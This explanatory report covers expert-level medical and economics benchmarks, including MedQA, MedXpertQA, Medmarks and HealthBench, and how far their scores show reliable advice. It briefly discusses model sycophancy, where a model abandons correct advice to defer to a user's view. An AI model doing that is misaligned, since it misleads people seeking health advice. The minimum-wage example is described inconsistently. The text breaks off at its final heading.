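# Expert-level medical and economics question benchmarks as measures of AI reliability in high-stakes advice

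## What do expert question benchmarks measure, and why are they used to judge advice?

An expert question benchmark is a fixed set of questions at the level of a professional exam. Researchers use it to measure what language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, know. The best-known medical sets, including MedQA, draw on medical licensing exams, and other researchers have written sets for economics and finance. Developers report the scores, and readers often take a high score as a sign that people can trust the model's advice about their health or money, but that inference depends on many further assumptions.

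### Two sample questions

Consider a question in the style of a medical licensing exam:

> A 31-year-old woman has lost 5 kg in two months and complains of palpitations and trembling hands. Blood tests confirm Graves' disease, a common cause of an overactive thyroid gland. She is seven weeks pregnant. Which treatment is most appropriate? (A) Methimazole (B) Propylthiouracil (C) Radioactive iodine (D) Levothyroxine

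The answer is B. Doctors prefer propylthiouracil early in pregnancy because methimazole carries a higher risk of serious birth defects at that stage. Now a question from an introductory economics course:

> A town has many employers who compete for the same workers. The government sets a minimum wage above the wage they now pay. According to the standard supply-and-demand model, does employment in the town rise, fall or stay the same?

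Here the answer is "fall".

Each of these is an *item*, a question plus whatever a scorer needs to mark the answer. The *answer key* is the answer that the benchmark's creators count as correct. To score the thyroid item, a program compares the letter the model chose with the key and gives one point for B and nothing for any other letter. *Accuracy* is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the key. A model that gets 180 of 200 such items right has an accuracy of 90%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way from sample size alone. Readers rarely see this margin. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

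Under this rule, every wrong answer scores zero. A model that picks methimazole, which doctors do prescribe later in pregnancy, gets the same score as one that picks radioactive iodine, which can destroy the fetus's thyroid gland.

The answer to the economics item is a word instead of a letter, and the simplest way to mark it is again to check for an exact match with the key. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least some items. But a program that looks for "fall" will mark "employment would decline" as wrong, even though the answer is right. Benchmark designers can prescribe a format, but then a model that knows the answer may still fail by getting the format wrong. Or they can use a *grader model*, a second language model that decides whether the answer agrees with the key. Grader models also make mistakes, so someone has to check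 a sample of their judgments against human ones.

Few people would type a question like the first one into a chatbot. The woman in it would more likely write something like "just found out I'm pregnant, 7 weeks I think, I take methimazole for my thyroid, is that ok?" Her message has no single-letter answer, so benchmark developers score open-ended replies with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that each carry positive or negative points. A rubric for her message might give 8 points for telling her to contact her doctor promptly about changing the drug, 4 for explaining that propylthiouracil is the usual choice at this stage, and 3 for naming symptoms that need urgent care, and subtract 8 for telling her to stop the tablets on her own. A reply that meets the first two criteria earns 12 of 15 possible points, or 80%. If it also tells her to stop the tablets in the meantime, its score drops to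 4 points, or 27%. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses physician-written rubrics in this way on a set called HealthBench.

### What counts as a good score

A percentage score means little unless it is compared with what professionals score on the same questions. The professionals' score, called the *expert baseline*, depends on the test conditions. A doctor with ninety seconds and no reference books will do worse than the same doctor with an afternoon and an internet connection. Bean and colleagues found that only about a third of benchmarks included a comparison with humans.

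In one comparison, OpenAI asked physicians to write replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then judged these replies and those of several models on accuracy, completeness, communication and other qualities, over 3,500 reviewed responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians. This result is to the model's credit, since the physicians worked under generous conditions. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the comparison covered only written replies to written messages. It did not include what a doctor who is unsure can do in a clinic, such as examine the patient or order a test.

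When the best models all score within a point or two of the maximum, the differences between them reflect chance and errors in the answer key as much as ability. The benchmark has then reached *saturation*, meaning that it no longer separates the models. Bean and colleagues note that standard benchmarks now saturate quickly. Saturation is good evidence that the models can answer the questions, but a higher score cannot show whether they can do what the questions were meant to represent.

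### Why researchers use exam questions

Expert question benchmarks are used partly because they are convenient. Exam questions come with an answer key, they cost little to run, and any laboratory can repeat the test. Hospitals hold the records of real patients and are often reluctant to share them for fear of breaking privacy rules. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) found that 60% of the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models over five years relied on public benchmarks built from medical exams.

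The other part of the reason is an intuition that most people share. Society already uses these exams to decide who may practise medicine, so a model that passes them ought to know what a doctor knows. Alaa and colleagues object that examiners refined the tests over decades by watching how people perform, and that nobody has good reason to assume the tests serve the same purpose for a language model. This seems right, because passing is good evidence of a person's competence only when other abilities usually accompany it. Someone who can answer the thyroid question has normally spent years on hospital wards and knows to ask about pregnancy when the notes leave it out. Researchers have to find out which other abilities a language model has when it can answer the same question.

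Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. That quality is the "construct", a term useful for qualities that cannot be measured directly, as temperature can be with a thermometer. Alaa and colleagues use depression as an example. A questionnaire that focused on sleep and appetite might predict quite well which patients a psychiatrist will diagnose, but it would still be a poor measure of depression if it neglected low mood. "Medical knowledge" and "sound financial judgement" are also constructs. A benchmark score summarises a model's answers to a particular set of questions, and the claim that the model "knows medicine" is an inference from that score.

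Alaa and colleagues tested this kind of inference using MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. They matched each question with ten real cases from a large academic medical centre in which a physician's plan named the same drug or diagnosis. They then measured how often a model that had answered the exam question correctly also got the matching cases right. If exam success carried over fully, this share would be close to 100%. It was 29% for GPT-4 and 56% for Llama 3, a model from Meta, even though GPT-4 had done better on the exam questions, with 71% accuracy compared with 54% for Llama 3.

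There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowers its figure for reasons that may have little to do with knowledge, and two cases with the same diagnosis can differ in every other way. Both models are also several generations old. The experiment is more useful for its method and for suggesting a likely cause of the gap that does not depend on the models' age. Exam writers put roughly what the candidate needs into a vignette, while a real patient's notes scatter the same facts among many that are irrelevant to the decision.

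### Health and money

Many people already ask chatbots about health and money. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions. In *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), the company reported that more than 200 million people a month ask it about finances, covering budgeting, investments and financial planning. Both figures are OpenAI's own, and because one is weekly and the other monthly, they don't show how much more common health questions are.

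Independent US polls about chatbots in general suggest that a large minority of adults use them for advice. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 20% use chatbots to get medical advice. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp), a Gallup report, found that 18% of those who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools for it. Three-quarters of American adults had sought such guidance, so roughly one adult in seven had used AI for it.

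Medicine and economics are useful fields for studying such advice because errors in either can be harmful and hard to undo. The thyroid item is an example from medicine. There is little direct evidence of harm from financial advice. *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (PBS News, 2026) cites a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com, a professional services platform, produced the survey, which relies on people's own accounts of why they lost money, so the figure is at best a rough indication that such losses occur.

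People who ask for expert advice usually can't check the answer themselves. In a poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, 56% of adults, and half of those who use AI, were not confident that they could tell true from false in what chatbots tell them. These readers have little to judge an answer by except how sure it sounds, so it matters that a model has good *calibration*, which is the match between the confidence it states and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. A model can be highly accurate but poorly calibrated if it states the same confidence when it is wrong as when it is right.

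Measurement is still possible because both fields have experts who can write an answer key or a rubric. OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians on its health evaluations. For personal finance, it built an internal benchmark with criteria developed with experts, and more than 50 finance professionals helped evaluate the product. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 79 out of 100 on that benchmark. The score combines response quality and accuracy in a weighted mix.

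The two fields differ in how much their experts have settled. The answer key to the minimum-wage item depends on the opening sentence, which describes a town with one dominant employer. Standard textbooks explain why a moderate minimum wage can raise employment there, but whether a real government should raise the minimum wage depends on disputed evidence and on whose income matters most. The key to an economics item is therefore often correct only under a model or assumption given in the question, whereas the key to the thyroid item is meant to be what a doctor should do. Economics items are also further from the advice people seek. Medical exam questions at least cover the same drugs and diseases as patients' questions, but someone deciding whether to pay off a mortgage early needs tax rules, interest rates and an honest look at their own spending, and labour-market theory would help very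 little with that.

### From a score to trustworthy advice

Spelled out, the reasoning that leads from a benchmark score to trust in a model's advice has four steps:

1. The score is accurate.
2. It reflects knowledge rather than recall of the items.
3. The knowledge survives real wording and real users.
4. The model states what it knows even when the user disagrees.

If all four hold, the model has something close to *reliability*, meaning it dependably gives correct and safe answers across wordings, repeated runs and users, not only on average. Losses at each step compound. Suppose a model answers 95% of items correctly and each of the three later steps preserves 90% of the correct answers that reach it. Then the user gets a correct answer about 69% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). These figures are invented, and a follow-up question may sometimes repair a wrong answer, but the example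 shows how a model with a high benchmark score can still give users mediocre results.

The first step can fail because of simple errors. The answer key may be wrong or out of date, a grader model may score a good answer incorrectly, or the question set may be too small to support a claimed difference in scores.

The second is threatened by *contamination*, which means that benchmark items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce "B" without working anything out. The risk is greatest when benchmarks reuse published material, and Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks took items from human exams and other existing sources. To test for contamination, researchers use a *perturbation*, a change to an item that should not affect the correct answer or the method of finding it. For example, B is still right if the woman is 33 instead of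 31. If accuracy falls when researchers make many such changes, the original score depended partly on the exact wording. Researchers can also change a fact that does matter. If the woman is not pregnant, B is no longer the best choice, and a model that still chooses it has learnt the item rather than the pharmacology.

A model may have the knowledge and still fail to deliver it at the third step. The exam vignette states that the patient is pregnant, but a user who does not know that this matters may leave it out, in which case the model should ask. Numbers raise a similar problem. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, with figures chosen to be easy to work with. Success on that exam does not predict success with awkward figures, and a household's mortgage can involve awkward figures. Even a correct reply helps only if the user understands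 it and acts on it.

The last step comes after the first answer. Suppose the model has advised the woman to ask her doctor about changing drugs, and she replies that her sister took methimazole all through a pregnancy and it was fine. That is no reason to withdraw the advice. If the model now agrees that there is nothing to discuss, it shows *deference*, a shift of its answer towards the user's stated view without good reason, which the research literature calls sycophancy. The model would be right to change its answer if she had replied instead that her specialist knew about the pregnancy and chose methimazole because she had reacted badly to the alternative. An ordinary exam item cannot distinguish deference from a justified change of answer, because the model answers once and nobody argues back.

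## How are medical exam question sets built, and what do current scores mean?

Most medical question sets begin as exams for people. A licensing board writes the questions and decides the correct answers, and researchers later copy them into a format that a program can score. A mistake at either stage stays in the benchmark, so it helps to know where the questions came from before drawing conclusions from a score.

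### From exam to benchmark

A typical licensing question opens with a clinical vignette, a short description of a patient. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), the testing company's model ranking page, gives an example from MedQA. A 27-year-old woman has chronic bronchitis and a genetic disease that involves a mutated chloride transporter. Her brother has similar infections and is infertile. The test-taker must choose what is likely to be true of a vitamin deficiency caused by her illness. The choices are that it may make blood vessels grow into the cornea, cause confusion with abnormal eye movements and unsteady walking, get worse with eating many raw eggs, or show up as slow blood clotting.

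The vignette doesn't name the disease. The candidate has to recognise cystic fibrosis, recall that it often damages the pancreas, and work out that the patient will then absorb fat poorly, and with it vitamins A, D, E and K. A lack of vitamin K slows blood clotting, so the last option is correct. The wrong options, which test designers call distractors, are real signs of other vitamin deficiencies (riboflavin, thiamine and biotin), but those vitamins dissolve in water and don't depend on fat absorption. Distractors like these take skill to write, because they must be plausible enough that a candidate can't find the answer by elimination.

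Exam boards check questions before candidates see them and sometimes again afterwards. Spain does the later check publicly for the MIR, the exam that decides who gets a publicly funded residency place. According to Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination*, the authorities release the questions and a provisional answer key after the exam. In 2026 they also published references supporting each answer. After challenges, they annulled six questions and replaced them from a reserve of ten.

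Turning an exam into a benchmark takes further work. In *Class of LLMs*, Correia, de Castro and colleagues (2026) built one from ENAMED, a new national exam for medical graduates in Brazil. They extracted the questions from PDF files, repaired answer options that the software had split apart, and dropped questions that the exam board had annulled or left out of its scoring, leaving 90 of the original 100. Published question sets are usually not updated. MedQA dates from 2020, so its answer key cannot reflect any guideline issued since.

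### The main sets

Five question sets account for much of the published testing. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the sources of four of them, and *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives exact sizes for three. The fifth, MMLU, is a general test of 57 subjects, of which medical researchers usually use six.

| Set | Source | Test items | Answer format | Score from guessing |
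|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US part) | US medical licensing exam questions | 1,273 | Four options | 25% |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams, 21 subjects | 4,183 | Four options | 25% |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of biomedical research papers | 500 | Yes, no or maybe | 33% |
| MMLU, six medical and biological subjects | Freely available exam and practice questions | 1,089 | Four options | 25% |
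| MedXpertQA (text part) | Expert-level questions in 17 specialties | 2,450 | About ten options | 10% |

PubMedQA differs from the other four sets because it tests reading a study more than treating a patient. The model reads a research abstract and uses its findings to answer a question with yes, no or maybe. An average over all five sets would therefore mix quite different abilities.

MedXpertQA is much harder than MedQA or MedMCQA. Across the 61 models that Warner and colleagues tested, the mean score was 78% on MedQA, 66% on MedMCQA and 24% on MedXpertQA. Many of those models are small, so the averages are a poor guide to how well the best ones perform. Luo and colleagues gave GPT-5 1,100 questions, 382 from MedXpertQA and the others from MedQA and MedMCQA, and it answered 74.4% correctly. If it got 90% of the others right, which is a guess, it got about 45% of the MedXpertQA questions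 right. Stronger models have come out since, so the best models probably have less room for improvement on MedXpertQA than the 24% average suggests.

One common way to make a hard set is to run existing models over a large pool of questions and keep those they get wrong. This also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 questions, 2% of them with a wrong key, and the models answer 90% of the sound questions correctly. The filter keeps the 980 sound questions that the models missed and nearly all of the 200 faulty ones, because a model that gives the medically correct answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. About 17% of the "hard" set would then have a wrong key. Experts therefore need to review the questions after filtering as well as before.

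### Saturation and sampling error

MedQA no longer separates the best models. Vals AI has archived its ranking, last updated on 16 April 2026. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, ranks first with 96.52%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 96.38% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA*, a 1,000-question version with results for 13 models, is also labeled saturated.

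The gap of 0.15 points between first and third place is far smaller than the sampling error. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 96% on the 1,273 US test questions, this is √(0.96 × 0.04/1,273), or 0.55 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times this in each direction, or about ±1.1 points. The same model could easily have scored 95% or 97% on another 1,273 questions of the same kind.

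Vals AI describes a larger baseline of 2,000 randomly selected questions, which would narrow the interval to about ±0.9 points. The US test set is smaller than that, so at least 727 of the questions must come from the parts of MedQA meant for training and tuning models. The published scores can't come from a single pass over 2,000 questions, because each question would be worth 0.05 points and a score of 96.52% would be impossible. The scores may also cover the altered versions the company made by adding racial stereotypes to each vignette, though its page doesn't say so. Even if they do, the interval would not shrink much, because asking the same question in several versions tells us little about how a model would do on new questions.

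Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than these separate intervals suggest, because an easy draw of questions raises both scores. The precision depends on how many questions only one model gets right. At about 96.4%, each model misses roughly 70 of 2,000. If they share 50 of those mistakes, only one model gets the right answer on about 40 questions. Chance alone would then often produce a gap of up to 12 questions, while the gap between o1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is 3.

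Larger gaps further down the table may be real but have little to do with medical knowledge. Command R+, a model from Cohere, is last with 2.65%, although random guessing would give 25%. Vals AI reports that the model had trouble with the required answer format and sometimes left out the letter, which is a more likely explanation than a lack of medical knowledge. Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, has 43.30% in the same table, while GPT-4o has 88.16%. On the harder mix of questions that Luo and colleagues used, both models scored about 58%. A difference in medical knowledge is unlikely to explain both results.

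### Errors in the answer key

If 3% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a test-taker who always gives the medically correct answer will score 97%. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong answers, which would be a reason to suspect it had seen them before. The highest meaningful score is therefore somewhere below 100%, and physicians would have to recheck the questions to determine exactly where.

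One example question published by Vals AI shows how an answer key can be open to doubt. A 71-year-old woman has felt tired for eight months, and her blood tests include an alkaline phosphatase level of 100 units per litre. Test-takers must choose the further test that would help most. The keyed answer is gamma-glutamyl transpeptidase, an enzyme that helps show whether a raised alkaline phosphatase comes from the liver. But many laboratories count 100 as normal, and a physician could reasonably prefer another of the options, ferritin, which is a marker of iron stores.

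The ranking offers a hint of such a ceiling. Nine models from OpenAI and Google score between 96.0% and 96.5%, and none of the newer ones has overtaken o1. They may all have lost points on the same faulty questions, though they could instead share the same gaps in knowledge.

In *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination*, Fernandes da Silva, Roeder and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the ENAMED exam five times each. All ten models chose B in every run on question 77, about the health knowledge of Indigenous peoples, where the preliminary answer key was D. The exam board later changed the key to B, but the published scores still use the preliminary key. With the correction, GPT-5's score would rise from 94.3% to 95.4%.

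Agreement among models doesn't prove an answer key wrong, however. Correia and colleagues describe a question about a 32-year-old woman whose first cervical smear shows a low-grade abnormality. Every model that missed it chose to refer her for colposcopy, a closer examination of the cervix, but Brazilian guidelines recommend repeating the smear after six months. The researchers suspect that guidelines from other countries dominate the training data. A patient in Brazil needs advice that follows Brazilian guidelines, and a high score on an American exam doesn't show whether a model will give it.

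### Contamination and new exams

MedQA has been public for six years, and Vals AI acknowledges that models may have trained on it. Developers rarely disclose their training data in enough detail to show whether they did. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing models on an exam written after training ended. If a model had succeeded mostly by memorising questions, its score should fall sharply on the new exam.

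The Spanish study is a good test of this kind. Carpio Salmerón and colleagues ran their models on 27 January 2026, two days after the questions were released, when GPT-5.2 had already been on the market for more than a month. At its highest-effort setting, GPT-5.2 answered 199 of 200 questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 198. A panel of 51 physicians who teach exam preparation scored 194 without books or internet access, and candidates who chose to submit their answer sheets averaged 131. Healthcademia funded the study, but its own chatbot scored only 171, so the results do not favor the sponsor's product. There is a small doubt about whether the models could use the internet on the text-only questions, because the study mentions switching off access only for the questions with images.

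The Brazilian results agree. The exam took place in October 2025, after the release of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Fernandes da Silva and colleagues found that these models scored 94.3% and 93.9%. The top score, 97.0%, went to Charcot, a system from the Brazilian company Voa Health, which supported the study and in which three of the researchers hold shares. Their paper calls the exam ENAMED 2026, but it appears to be the one that Correia and colleagues call ENAMED 2025, since the subject of question 77 matches. Correia and colleagues left out the questions the board had excluded, and GPT-5 scored 97.8%, missing two of 90 questions. In the other study, it missed about five of 99 after the correction to question 77. Some of a model's apparent errors may come from questions that the board itself considered unfit, although the two teams also used different prompts.

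So memorised questions are unlikely to explain most of the high scores. But a new exam resembles earlier ones in style and topics, so a model that has read many past papers will have an advantage. Multiple-choice questions also contain more clues to the answer than they appear to. When Carpio Salmerón and colleagues withheld the images from 24 questions, many models still did well, and the exam teachers got all 24 right. The written description and the options were enough, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash doesn't provide a list of options.

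GPT-5.2 scored 99.5% on the Spanish exam but 94.13% on MedQA in the ranking by Vals AI. The Spanish exam may be easier, and the settings may have differed. But we would also expect a gap in this direction if public challenges had removed faulty questions from the Spanish exam and nobody had removed them from MedQA, where they would limit the highest score a model could reasonably reach.

### Why some items reveal more than others

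Accuracy gives every question the same weight, even though a question that every model gets right tells us nothing about which model is better. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates how informative each question is. In the version that Luo and colleagues used, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models. Take two models with abilities of 1 and −1, and a question of difficulty 0. If its discrimination is 2, the stronger model has an 88% chance of answering correctly and the weaker one 12%. If its discrimination is 0.3, the chances are 57% and 43%, and the answers reveal very little. Now take a very easy question, with difficulty −3 and discrimination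 2. Models with abilities of 1 and 2 will both answer it correctly more than 99.9% of the time. A saturated benchmark consists mostly of questions like that.

Luo and colleagues fitted this formula to the answers of 80 models, separately for 11 medical topics. Ranking the models by estimated ability instead of accuracy barely changed the order. The top five were the same, while GPT-4o moved from seventh to sixth and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from tenth to twelfth. The method seems more useful for finding bad questions. Fifteen questions had negative discrimination, meaning that stronger models were more likely to miss them. In one, about rapid prototyping, the intended answer was "All of the above", but imprecise wording in the other options made it unsound. However, 80 models is a small sample for this purpose. The average difficulty estimate was 9.5 while the median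 was −0.5, which suggests that the estimates for some questions were very inaccurate.

Exam boards use the same family of methods on human candidates, but their difficulty estimates only partly apply to models. Correia and colleagues found a correlation of −0.47 between the official difficulty of each Brazilian question and the share of models that answered it correctly. Models often solved questions that were hard for people but depended on memorised facts, and failed easier ones that depended on context. This supports Alaa and colleagues' objection that exam designers tuned these tests to people.

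### What Medmarks changes

Warner and colleagues released the Medmarks suite in May 2026 to address several of these problems by running 30 public benchmarks under common rules. The scoring program accepts the letter of the right option, its text, or both, so that models don't lose marks for formatting. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a brief answer. For most multiple-choice sets, each question is also run three times, once with the options in their original order and twice with the order shuffled. On a set of 100 unusual medical questions, the scores of xAI's Grok 4 varied by only 2 percentage points when the order stayed fixed, but by 11 across shuffled runs, which is more than the gap between first and fortieth place in the MedQA ranking.

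Medmarks also includes medical calculations, hospital records and open-ended questions. Grader models score the open-ended answers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the tasks with a checkable answer but eighth of twelve models on the open-ended tasks, where GPT-5.2 came first.

Warner and colleagues use a win rate to combine results from such different tasks. On each benchmark, a model earns one point for every other model it outscores and half a point for a tie, and larger benchmarks get somewhat more weight in the average. This avoids adding up percentages that mean different things, but even a tiny lead counts as a full win, so on a saturated set like MedQA some of the wins will be noise. A win rate also doesn't measure how often a model is right, which is what a patient would want to know. And because all 30 sets are public, models may have seen the test questions during training. The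 suite also packages eight of the sets, including MedQA, so that developers can train models on their training portions.

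## How are open-ended medical answers graded?

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, scores open-ended replies with rubrics, and other developers now report results on it too.

### How HealthBench turns a reply into a score

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. OpenAI built the set with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and its rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The conversations are meant to resemble real ones, but language models generated most of them, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes in a comparison with its own Chinese benchmark. Others came from people trying to provoke mistakes, or started from search queries.

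Each item is a conversation with its own rubric, usually of about 11 criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. The grader model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides for each criterion whether the reply meets it. The item's score is then

score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

and the benchmark score is the average over all items. Suppose a father writes that his six-year-old, who weighs 20 kg, has had a temperature of 38.6 °C since this morning, and asks how much paracetamol she can have. An invented rubric for his message might look like this:

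| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives a dose based on her weight and says how often to repeat it | +7 |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | +6 |
| Asks whether she has taken anything else that contains paracetamol | +5 |
| Uses words a parent will understand | +2 |
| Suggests aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children | −10 |

The positive points add up to 20. A clear reply with a dose and the warning signs earns 15 of them, or 75%. If it also mentions that aspirin would work, it loses 10 points and scores 5, or 25%. A reply that only recommends aspirin, in plain words, scores 2 − 10 = −8 points, or −40%.

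The second reply contains advice that could seriously harm the child, but it still gets a positive score because good points can offset bad ones. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) instead sets an item's score to zero if the reply contains any safety-critical error. A parent would probably prefer that rule, but it makes the result depend heavily on which errors the designers call critical and whether the grader notices them.

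The size of the penalties also affects the score. If the aspirin penalty were 5 points instead of 10, the second reply would score 50%. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark with rubrics drawn from clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for weighting one criterion above another and no formal link to the medical evidence. Few panels of physicians would agree on every weight, but publishing the reason for each would at least let outsiders challenge it.

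### Does the grader agree with physicians?

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made for this comparison. Usually two physicians judged each case, deciding whether a reply met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

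The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI therefore reports macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight and has a maximum of 1. A grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44, and GPT-4.1 scores 0.709. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians ranges from 55% to 75% depending on the topic, and so does agreement between one physician and another.

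The grader is roughly as good as a second physician, but this is only partly reassuring because physicians often disagree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas found that very little of the variation came from some physicians being stricter than others. Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous (28.0%) than when it contained no uncertainty (13.2%). When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed 13.4% of the time, almost the same as with no uncertainty. Fuller conversations might therefore make grading more consistent, but missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation.

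Random grading errors matter less than these figures suggest because they mostly cancel out over thousands of items, but consistent errors don't. For example, if a grader model gives higher scores to the style of its own family, every model from the same developer benefits. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds that this self-preference in medical evaluation varies with answer length, in opposite directions on two tasks. A correction that works on one benchmark may therefore fail on another.

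### Errors that no criterion mentions

A common dose of paracetamol for a child is 15 mg per kilogram, which is 300 mg for the girl in the example. Suppose the reply recommends 3,000 mg, enough to risk damaging her liver. The first criterion requires a dose based on weight but doesn't specify the amount. A grader that checks only whether the reply gives a weight-based dose will mark the criterion as met, so the score stays at 75%.

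In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They took replies by OpenAI's o3 to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one error into a copy of each, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or false reassurance about chest pain. Automatic checks confirmed that the error was present and the rest of the reply was intact. Twelve reviewers with clinical training or experience examined 117 pairs of original and altered replies, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

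The original and the damaged reply most often tied. Farrow and colleagues report the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half. A perfect rubric would score 1 and random choice would score 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599, which is about what would result if, for example, 60% of pairs tied, the original won 30% and the damaged reply won 10%. Ties were still the most common result when the grader was replaced with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so a better grader would not solve the problem by itself.

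Wrong doses were among the errors rubrics missed most often, even though the reviewers agreed they mattered. This makes sense, because a rubric's author can foresee that a model might fail to send someone to hospital, but can't foresee every wrong number it might write. The study doesn't show how often models make such errors on their own, and nobody had verified that the original replies were free of mistakes. Still, a high HealthBench score is better evidence that a reply includes what physicians wanted than that everything in it is true.

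Farrow and colleagues also tried a program that splits a reply into claims and searches the web for evidence on each. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, it caught about 78% of the inserted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original replies, and without a physician's check there is no way to know how many of those claims were wrong.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released a second benchmark, HealthBench Professional, together with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. It covers three kinds of questions from clinicians: consultations about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote both the conversations and the rubrics. *MDIA* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system on the benchmark, reports that OpenAI reduced 15,079 initial conversations to 525 tasks.

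The benchmark's examples were deliberately selected to be hard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third come from red-teaming, in which physicians tried to expose weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. A score on this set therefore doesn't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. For example, GPT-5.4 in the clinicians' version of ChatGPT scored 59.0 on the benchmark, while physicians who tried the product in their everyday work before launch rated 99.6% of replies in 6,924 conversations safe and accurate. Both figures come from OpenAI, and the second measures only safety and accuracy, whereas a reply graded with a rubric can also lose points for leaving out something useful.

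Farrow and colleagues counted an average of 2.16 rubric criteria per question in HealthBench Professional, compared with 11.45 in HealthBench. They also found that HealthBench Professional scores distinguished original from damaged replies hardly better than chance. The newer benchmark may be better than HealthBench at ranking strong models but worse at detecting a wrong dose.

### The correction for length

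A longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, doubling a reply's length was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places in its rank on one set of clinical questions. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) offers a more benign explanation, that longer answers to the same question score higher because they cover more of the rubric. In that paper's experiment, answers by Claude Sonnet 5 were more than twice as long as those by GPT-5.6 Luna, yet the two models' average scores were almost equal (0.868 and 0.875). But these answers were only about 230 to 520 characters long, much shorter than typical HealthBench replies, and a difference in quality between the two models could have hidden a reward for length.

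Even if extra length earns points only by adding relevant content, a clinician with ten minutes may not want all of it. OpenAI now adjusts the scores. A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score, longer ones lose points and shorter ones gain them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its current flagship model, gives the penalty on HealthBench Professional as 1.47 points per 500 characters. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 before adjustment, with replies that averaged 3,185 characters:

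- Characters above 2,000: 3,185 − 2,000 = 1,185
- Penalty: 1,185 / 500 × 1.47 = 3.5 points
- Adjusted score: 68.2 − 3.5 = 64.7

Adjusting for length can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, the penalty is 3.92 points per 500 characters. KMed-31B, a model from another developer, wrote replies of about 4,100 characters on this subset, while those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 1,700. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives adjusted scores of 25.25 for KMed-31B and 41.21 for Sol. Undoing the adjustment puts KMed-31B slightly ahead, at roughly 41.7 to Sol's 38.9.

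Changing the neutral length from 2,000 characters would shift every model's score by the same amount, so it would not affect their ranking. The size of the penalty does affect the ranking, and a linear penalty gives odd results at extreme lengths. For example, the formula taken literally would give an empty reply 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard.

### Current scores and the noise ceiling

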